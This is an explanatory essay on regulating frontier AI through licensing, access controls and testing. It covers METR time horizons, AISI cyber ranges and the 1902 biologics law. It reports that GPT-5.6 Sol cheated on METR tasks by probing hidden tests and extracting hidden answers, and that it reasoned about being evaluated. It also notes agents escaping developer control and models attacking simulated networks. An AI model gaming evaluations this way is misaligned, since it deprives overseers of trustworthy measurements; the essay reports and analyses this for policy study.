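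Justicz's experience supports giving outsiders access. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine software in Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and within two hours found a severe flaw that could let hackers take control of servers. He reported it, and the volunteers who maintain the software released a fix. A program limited to banks and security companies would have excluded him. He estimates that he spent about $5,000 of his own money to find several such flaws, so the model's price may also exclude people who would pass the vetting.

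OpenAI's main reply is that it can admit many more people by using clear criteria and automated checks than by hand-picking them. In April it promised to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Individuals on the list of supported applicants can prove their identity without knowing anyone at the company, and can start with a lower tier that requires less trust.

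The rules of late 2026 only partly fulfill this promise. Individuals can't apply for Red, however good their records, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. On several of the newest general models, including GPT-6 Astra, Red members get fewer refusals, while Blue members get ordinary safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue members on Astra too. It also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is hard for an automated check to measure and may favor a large security company over an unknown researcher.

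OpenAI has also tried to reduce the cost. It committed $10 million in credits to security teams, and some of the first went to smaller specialist companies such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits. By April, a separate program had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. Another program offers OpenAI's models through security companies' products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A small hospital could then use a restricted model without applying for access itself, but only in the ways its security supplier had chosen.

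Subsidies help people who can't pay but do nothing for someone the developer won't approve. A government may also exclude foreign researchers by nationality, as the American order against Anthropic's models did in June 2026. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses how access programs can include a wide range of researchers without entrenching existing inequalities. It recommends standard procedures for granting access, which in the United States could come from the National AI Research Resource, a program that provides academics with computing power.

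Shevlane takes seriously the worry that developers would have too much power, especially if they also profit from selling access. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the standards and require developers to give some outside researchers access. But he doubts that publishing a model's weights would give ordinary people much more power. Anyone could use the model, including employers who want to monitor staff and governments that want to suppress dissent, and no one would gain any say over how others used it.

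## The case against all three substitutes

Many people who oppose licensing AI developers also oppose having the government approve each model. Some doubt that officials could write workable rules for either. Others fear that licenses or lists of approved users would concentrate power in a few companies and officials, even if the licensing office were perfectly competent. Most of these critics would rather regulate what people do with AI and protect the targets it could be used to attack.

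### Criteria that no one has written

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask whether the technology that each kind of regulation needs exists, and whether an agency could run it. The 11 authors are mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford. They include Cuéllar, who, with Hadfield, had proposed a national register of large models in 2023.

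"AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" finds gaps in all four tools it examines: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A disclosure law might require companies to mark AI-written text, for example, but researchers dispute whether anyone can do this reliably. Auditing needs common standards and independent auditors, and the AI auditing industry is still young. Even in finance, which has had both for decades, the board that oversees American auditors expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

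A registration law has to say which models it covers. If it covers models with dangerous abilities, officials need an agreed way to measure those abilities, and researchers haven't produced one. A model can also cross the threshold for dangerous abilities after officials have excluded it, sometimes only because someone finds a better way to phrase requests. Thresholds based on size or computation are easier to apply but go out of date.

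Companies can also design products to avoid a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed a slower chip that fell just below the limit. An AI developer might similarly adjust a model so that it no longer meets the test for registration but keeps the ability that worried the regulator. Officials would then have to work out whether the change had reduced the danger or only exempted the model from registration.

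Someone also has to check what companies file. Guha and colleagues point to the federal database in which sponsors of clinical trials must record their results. In one sample, almost 55% of trials violated the reporting rules, although sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Health officials had avoided punishing anyone. A broad registration rule could also overwhelm the office that runs the register. Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models when the article was written, so if only 1% had required registration, officials would have had at least 1,200 entries to check.

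The article sees some value in registers. People who report accidents need a common name for each model, so that officials can tell whether two reports concern the same one. There is also evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. But much of what the public knows about large models comes from academic and open-source researchers. If registering is too much trouble for them, the government could know less than before.

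Licensing has all these problems, and it also requires the agency to set criteria for granting and withdrawing licenses, often before it has seen the models. A crash test is useful because engineers know how cars crash and can reproduce it. But researchers call general-purpose models "taskless" because people keep finding new uses for them after release. An agency can't easily set a standard for a model without knowing how people will use it, which is one reason some critics deny that safety is a property of a model.

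The agency must also decide when an update requires a new license. The FDA has relevant experience, having approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. It has begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their original application and make them without applying again. But this option doesn't cover changes for a new setting or group of patients, and medical devices do much narrower jobs than frontier models.

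Vague rules could also cause legal problems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the US Constitution doesn't rule out licensing AI models. But the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, so that the developer receives fair procedures before losing that interest.

Supporters can reply that criteria for licensing a company are easier to write, because rules about who may access the weights don't depend on what customers do with the model. The objection that models have no set task is much stronger against licensing a model's release than against licensing the company. Officials could also develop criteria through practice. Guha and colleagues suggest that, before any licensing begins, regulators try "regulatory sandboxes," in which companies test new products under supervision and both sides learn what can go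 wrong.

This reply still depends on the disputed claim that well-run companies build less dangerous models, and it doesn't solve the problem of deciding who needs a license.

### One office for every danger

In April 2026, after Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview widely, Dean Ball argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that AI needs more regulation than earlier software did. But Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating AI companies by their spending, rejected both nationalizing the leading companies and licensing them as the FDA licenses drugs.

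Ball thinks frontier AI poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to handle. He also expects the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on any such body. Much of the economy will come to depend on frontier AI, and he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over such a widely useful technology.

He would start by requiring companies to be open about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and by funding CAISI and other agencies to test for dangers to national security. Private organizations would then inspect the largest developers to check that their safeguards match their claims. He names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would do similar work. Companies might pressure the office that licenses these verifiers, although it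 would decide only who may inspect AI developers, not who may build models.

Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation when he wrote this. In June he announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6 to lead a new policy team, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. A licensing agency would regulate his new employer, so he now has an interest in the question. It isn't obvious whether that interest favors licensing, since OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023.

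A narrower license, like the one Anderljung and colleagues propose, would meet part of Ball's objection. The licensing body could deal only with dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Guha and colleagues count at least eight federal agencies that already have some authority over AI, and those agencies could keep regulating its use in medicine, lending or hiring.

The US government already has the power to stop a model without a licensing agency, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed. A licensing law could require officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court.

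Ball could answer that an emergency power, which officials use rarely, does less damage than a permission every developer needs all the time. The disagreement is partly about how officials would behave with the power to license, and the United States has no experience licensing frontier developers.

### What happened to radio licenses

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he argues that a license is primarily a way to exclude people, and that companies use their licenses to protect their position.

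The government issued broadcast licenses to prevent stations from interfering with each other, and it also expected licensees to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time, the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop these expectations, but the licensees kept their protection from rivals. Wheeler says the licenses gave them economic power, which they turned into political power. He thinks the result could be similar if the government licensed only the largest AI developers.

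He also compares open-weight models to pirate radio. One illegal station that the FCC shut down consisted of an ordinary laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. AI may be harder to police, because the FCC can trace a pirate station's signal, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't broadcast anything.

Wheeler would keep two parts of Altman's licensing proposal, a set of standards and a new federal agency to enforce them, but he would apply the standards to all AI providers. The standards would cover a product's effects and leave its design to the manufacturer. His favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that emitted a weak radio signal and so had to meet the FCC's limits.

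An engineer can measure a toy's radio signal before the toy goes on sale, but no one can measure most of the harm an AI model might do that way. Standards based on effects may work for fraud or discrimination, since victims can complain and a regulator can examine records. They are less useful for an attack that kills thousands before anyone has observed the effect. Wheeler's critics include some fellow opponents of licensing. Guha and colleagues advise against a single new AI agency because they think it would duplicate existing agencies' work and might hire away their experts.

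Supporters of licensing can point out that radio is a special case. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the government has to ration licenses. An AI license could go to every company that meets the conditions, as a driver's license goes to everyone who passes the test. Wheeler notes that AI models, unlike the airwaves, are not scarce. His experience is better evidence that licensees' duties can weaken over time than that licensing must create a monopoly.

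Expensive conditions can still keep companies out as effectively as a quota. Exempting small companies would reduce this effect, but Guha and colleagues criticize a 2023 Senate bill for licensing only platforms with large sales and many users, noting that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. How much a license would protect large companies therefore depends on the cost of its conditions and on its exemptions, and no one has settled either for frontier AI.

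### A license that criminals can ignore

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a government couldn't enforce a licensing law for long. Criminals would train models without applying for a license. Requiring data centers to report their biggest customers would catch these criminals only as long as training a dangerous model takes a lot of computing power.

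Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of how costs fall. Between 2012 and 2019, it became 44 times cheaper to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance. Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023, took 384 chips and two months to train, or about 553,000 hours of chip time. At the hourly rates Narayanan and Kapoor list, that would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimate a total below $1 million because bulk buyers usually pay less than the hourly rate.

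They conclude that licensing the most powerful models would work for "a few years" at most. After that, too many people could afford to train a model with the same abilities for the police to watch them all. The estimate depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they fell as fast as they did for image recognition, a model that cost $150 million to train would cost $1 million after a little over nine years. Under the projection cited in *Certified Safe*, the same drop would take only four years.

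Supporters of licensing can accept this and still want the law. The threshold could rise as older abilities became common, so the license would always cover the newest ones and society would have a few years to prepare for each. Whether that is enough time depends on how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving only a handful of companies to build the best models. If thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. If every employer uses the same model to read résumés, an applicant it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and their products could influence millions of people's opinions. They would have more influence over policy too, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.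 Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate advanced models.

The two arguments could both be true, even though a law that anyone can ignore seems unlikely to give a few companies control of the market. Honest start-ups might obey the law while criminals ignored it, in which case licensing would reduce competition without reducing crime.

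But few criminals train their own models. If a license stopped a law-abiding company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, criminals who would have downloaded them couldn't. This reply works only if they can't download a similar model from a developer in another country, so it depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

### Who gets the full model

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' white paper, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects to access control even if it works as intended. His premise is that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. He concludes that a government that insists on safety has to keep the model itself away from the public and let people use only a restricted service.

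The company's own staff still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. Howard expects anyone who wants power to try to get the same access, whether by stealing the weights, bribing an employee, or seeking a senior job at the company or the agency that regulates it. A large corporation could train its own model, which he thought would cost around $100 million. He predicts the government would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, because the chips that train AI models also run video games.

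Howard argues that licensing would do the most damage in the future it is meant for, one in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. The few people with full access could then become more powerful than any government. If AI is instead useful but not overwhelmingly powerful, licensing will be unnecessary and a few companies may profit unfairly from the licensing, which he thinks society could live with. He would rather let everyone use the best models, because most people are not criminals and many would help find and counter threats.

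Hugging Face's investigation with open-weight models and Justicz's discovery of the Ubuntu flaw, both in 2026, give this argument some support.

Defenders of access control can respond that most of the gap Howard describes doesn't come from regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to keep their best models' weights private, and they do so without any licensing law, so repealing one wouldn't make those weights public. A licensing law widens the gap only if it stops someone from publishing a model or building a competitor.

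It also may not be enough that most people mean well. Suppose a million people download a model and ten of them want to kill as many strangers as possible. If the ten attack software, the other 999,990 can use the same model to find and fix the flaws. If the ten release a contagious disease, one success could kill many people before the others produce a vaccine, which may take months. Howard's conclusion requires defenders to gain more from open models than attackers do, which may be true of some dangers and false of others. Experts still disagree about which.

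### Protecting targets and punishing misuse

Critics of licensing propose securing the physical means of causing harm, which doesn't depend on who built a model or who has a copy. Besides advice, a person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory. Howard would secure these, including benchtop DNA printers that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. He says making all such printers safe would be a big job, but much smaller than controlling the world's computers.

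Guha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own test. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots gave students without scientific training the names of four viruses that might cause a pandemic and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found the same four viruses, and much of the general advice, on Wikipedia. They suggest investigating laboratories outside an industry group whose members screen DNA orders, and auditing contractors that handle pathogens.

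The comparison shows that the chatbots of 2023 added little to what was already public. It doesn't show the same about later models. But better models strengthen the case for guarding laboratories, because the guards work whichever model a criminal has used.

This alternative keeps some of the tools that its supporters reject for AI. A DNA company that checks its customers is controlling access, and a government that decides which laboratories may handle a virus is licensing them. But these checks apply to physical goods, which people can't copy for free as they can a model's weights.

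Other dangers involve many more targets. Millions of computers run software with undiscovered flaws, and their owners may take months to install a fix. Howard would also require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks beforehand in some cases. The rule would cover a power company that gives an AI system control of its equipment, but not an outsider who uses AI to break in.

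For most other uses, Howard would rely on liability. A person who does harm with AI would be responsible for it, while the developer usually would not be, unless it had been negligent or had clearly contributed. The threat of paying damages works best on people a court can find who have enough money to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion puts an AI system in charge of a chemical plant, creating a 1% chance of an accident that would cost others $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million. Because the company can't lose more than it is worth, its own expected loss is only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk.

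Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. AI agents have since escaped their developers' control, so a rule about use would have to cover how a developer uses its own models before selling them. Officials would then need to inspect the company, much as they would under a license.

Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular uses would probably leave some of the most severe risks uncovered. Howard complains that they assumed this without studying it. He has a point, but he didn't measure the remaining risk either. If secure laboratories and better software would prevent nearly all of the worst harm, a license for AI developers would add little. If a determined group could still get past these defenses with a model's help, the government would have reason to control the model too.

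## Can testing tell a safe model from a dangerous one?

To control the most dangerous models, a government first has to find them, and a test can miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only 32% of the flagged models are dangerous. Of the 860 models that pass, five (0.6%) are dangerous.

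This test is still useful. Before testing, the regulator would have put the chance that a given model was dangerous at 5%. A flag makes that chance about six times higher, and a pass makes it almost nine times lower. If the test flagged safe and dangerous models equally often, neither result would change the 5% estimate.

But a regulator who refused every flagged model would block about two safe models for each dangerous one. The regulator could try to reduce these mistakes by testing the flagged models again. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 50 models would fail both tests, and 81% of those would be dangerous. But two tests often share a flaw. For example, if both use unrealistically simple computer networks, both may flag a model that can only break into simple networks.

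Repeating a test can also help a developer get a dangerous model approved. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator therefore needs to see every result, including failures.

The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and regulators don't have real ones to replace them. To measure a test's error rates, a regulator would need many models that it had already classified as safe or dangerous by some other means.

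### What 10,000 harmless answers can rule out

Testers can also estimate how often a single model gives a dangerous answer. Suppose they send it 10,000 requests and every answer is harmless. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, when n is large:

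p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a model that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million requests. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, testers would need three million harmless answers in a row, and a service that then answered a billion requests might still fail 1,000 times.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 100 questions and send each one in 100 slightly different wordings, they may learn little more from the 10,000 trials than from 100.

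Drug regulators can rely on statistics like these more than AI regulators can, partly because the required trials help produce enough cases of side effects to count, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Patients also don't try to cause side effects, so the rate in a trial is a reasonable guide to the rate among later patients.

The rule of three doesn't apply to requests from people who want to misuse a model, because they choose requests to make it fail. If a safe opens with one six-digit code, a tester who tries 10,000 codes at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and can then correctly report that fewer than 0.03% of codes open it. But a thief who knows the code will open the safe every time. Similarly, a model might answer dangerously to only one random request in a billion, while an attacker who has found the right wording can get a dangerous answer whenever he likes and tell others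 how to do the same.

Testers can search for such wordings deliberately, as red teams do, which tells them much more than sending random requests. Finding one shows that the safeguard can fail, although people may still disagree about how much the failure matters, as they did over Claude Fable 5. If the testers find none, they know only that they didn't succeed in the time they had, and they have no simple formula for calculating from that a limit on what a more patient attacker could do.

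### An email that anyone might send

More trials won't help if the danger depends on something outside the model, as it did with the payroll thief. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, no one can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and in what setting.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to read the attached file. That text is harmless, and the model never sees the malicious attachment, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. No filter that reads only requests and answers can block the criminal's email and allow an honest one if their text is identical.

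The same applies to propaganda. Even if a model never wrote a false sentence, someone could have it summarize real news stories and then put the summaries in a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Engineers in older fields avoid this problem by limiting where people may use a product. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where it will be used, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. Frontier model safety work typically considers dangers that don't depend on the application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. The traditional method suits a model with one narrow job better than a general-purpose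 one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful no matter who asks for them. Their essay originally gave nonconsensual sexual images as another example, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. They still think it is reasonable for a developer to block all sexual images of people, even consensual ones, because honest users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write any email. Whether to block something therefore depends partly on how much honest users lose when a model wrongly refuses.

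A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues against ruling out safety measures inside the model, because they sometimes work better than measures around it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for red teaming. They want it to give early warning of what attackers can do, so that people can improve defenses such as email scanners. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has a reason not to look for dangers it can't prevent.

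Their argument is mostly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. For example, testers can check whether an AI agent tends to exceed its instructions without knowing who the customer will be.

### Models that outgrow the test

Testers also have trouble measuring what a model can do, even when they don't need to know who will use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives them software tasks and compares the results with how long human experts need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve that predicts how often the model will succeed at tasks of a given length. The curve has roughly this form:

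chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and b determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t = h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. For example, if h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, rather than how long it can work.

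METR can locate h only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimates had become imprecise even before then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability.

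In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a number at all, because the model often cheated. In some tasks it exploited its submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
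|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Better statistics alone wouldn't resolve this, because the right way to count a stolen answer depends on which danger the test is meant to detect. Stealing the answer is a failure in a test of programming, but a regulator worried about hacking might reasonably count it as a success.

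METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI provided. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The measured times that humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting for noise in these times might reduce the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error in the human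 times as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tests are therefore better evidence of how fast the industry is moving than of what any single model can do, and a regulator has to approve or refuse individual models.

A single time horizon can also hide large differences between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs and found that even within software, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

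Results inside AI companies suggest that tests with tidy, self-contained tasks may overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

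This matters more for predicting AI's usefulness than for predicting its use in crime. An employer may find a 46% success rate unacceptable, but a hacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

METR has since tried to raise the upper limit of what its tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November update, whose full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A regulator can learn from such tasks about abilities that automatic scoring misses, but people have to grade them, which takes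 longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and said, partly for this reason, that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior.

### Breaking into simulated companies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more success at telling models apart. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and directs models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with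 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's shorter tests had been much worse at separating the models. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of a set of apprentice-level hacking puzzles, but UC Today reports that several other frontier models did about as well. A regulator who used only the puzzles could have missed the difference that appeared when a model had to combine many steps.

The difference between companies didn't last long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions skeptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. By May, GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

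Mythos Preview's failure on a second range, Cooling Tower, proved less informative than its success on the first. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, and Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

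Even without an update, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. AISI also limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can process in each attempt. The limit on the ranges was 100 million tokens, and AISI expected models to do better with more. On its shorter tasks, the limit is only 2.5 million. Without that limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon, so it accepts scores that understate what they can do.

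In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. The models started without a password and had to gain control of the fictional company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one other run cut short by a technical fault.

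Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts would rule out, at the usual 5% level, a true success rate below about 78% on this range. The models also developed methods that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

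AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it every time, so their success rates can't show which is the better hacker. AISI could still compare them by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

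The result has limits. A setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff watched for attacks, and AISI had turned off one of the defenses built into Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't include. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped review the range's security, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But the agency thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

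AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking turned off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. This is the right test for a regulator who fears that someone will steal the weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards. To judge the service that customers use, the regulator would also have to test the safeguards, and an attacker could again choose requests that the testers hadn't tried.

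### What a regulator can conclude from a test

Testing works best for showing that a model has an ability. For example, Zero Energy shows that the Astra models can plan and carry out a long attack by themselves, although its flaws leave doubt about which real networks they could break into. Access control needs rough findings like this about what a model can do.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, though sometimes possible. If a model fails at beginners' exercises even with competent testers, good tools and plenty of time, a regulator can reasonably conclude that it won't take over a company's network. AISI says the best models were at about that level two years before it tested Mythos Preview. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps may have failed to finish only because it needed a larger budget, better software around it or another attempt. The regulator would also have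 to repeat the test after each update, since AISI's finding about Cooling Tower was out of date within about a month.

No test of a model can show who will use it, so someone still has to examine the customers.

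## Can a regulator judge a developer better than its model?

Licensing developers reduces danger only if officials can judge a company's conduct more easily than its models, and if good conduct leads to safer models. American health officials made the same two assumptions about vaccine makers when they began regulating them. They couldn't determine everything in a vial of vaccine, so they licensed the facilities where companies filled the vials.

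### The 1902 law on vaccines and antitoxins

Biologics are medicines made from living things. In 1901 the two most important were smallpox vaccine, which producers grew on calves, and diphtheria antitoxin. To make antitoxin, a laboratory injected a horse with increasing doses of the poison that diphtheria bacteria produce, waited for the horse to develop immunity, and bottled the serum from its blood.

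A part-time bacteriologist and a janitor made the St. Louis health department's antitoxin. One of their horses developed tetanus a few days after they had drawn its blood. The department had run out of older serum, so it released the new serum without testing it on guinea pigs. The serum, which the department had labeled with the date of an earlier bleeding, killed thirteen children.

That fall, about 80 recently vaccinated people in Camden, New Jersey, developed tetanus, and 11 of them died. Almost all the vaccine came from one company, H.K. Mulford, but the local board of health couldn't find a contaminated sample and blamed infection of the vaccination wounds. The deaths also scared people away from diphtheria antitoxin, which worked. Diphtheria deaths in Chicago rose by a third in November 1901 as parents refused it.

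In 1902 Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which banned interstate sales of vaccines, serums, antitoxins and similar products unless they came from an establishment with an annual license from the Public Health Service. Each label had to show the license number and an expiration date. The large manufacturers wanted the law, partly because they feared that cities and states would otherwise start making biologics themselves, and partly because strict standards might drive out smaller competitors.

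Inspectors visited each plant before it got a license. They recommended refusing four of the first ten, two of which then fixed their faults and passed. Several other companies closed rather than let the inspectors in. The inspectors could tell good plants from bad ones without knowing which vials contained tetanus.

The act contained little about how to make or test biologics, so the service added requirements. In 1905 it began supplying a standard antitoxin that companies could use to measure the strength of their own. A 1906 rule made companies test every batch of smallpox vaccine for bacteria, with a special check for tetanus, and rules on manufacturing followed in 1909. The service also began approving individual batches before companies could sell them. Contamination fell sharply, but it is hard to say how much the licenses contributed, because the licenses, the batch tests and the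 better plants were all introduced within a few years.

Officials also worried that a license would imply a product worked. At first they thought they had no power to refuse a product just because it didn't work, and they didn't want worthless medicines to carry a federal license number, so they interpreted the law narrowly and left many products outside it. An AI license could similarly mislead customers if they took it as proof that a company's models were safe, when officials had judged only how the company operated.

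### Why the process was the product

Regulators of biologics used to say that "the process is the product." A chemist can check an aspirin tablet by confirming that it contains the right molecule and very little else. But no laboratory could fully describe the mixture in a serum, so the best evidence that two batches were alike was that the company had made them the same way.

Another reason was statistical. Testing a vaccine uses it up, so a company can test only a sample of each batch. Suppose a vaccine that should contain only dead virus has d live particles per liter, scattered at random, and the company tests v liters. The chance that the test finds nothing is:

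chance of missing = e^(−dv)

If there is one live particle per liter and each dose is a milliliter, about one dose in 1,000 contains live virus. Testing a full liter would still miss the virus 37% of the time. The company would have to test three liters to reduce that to 5%.

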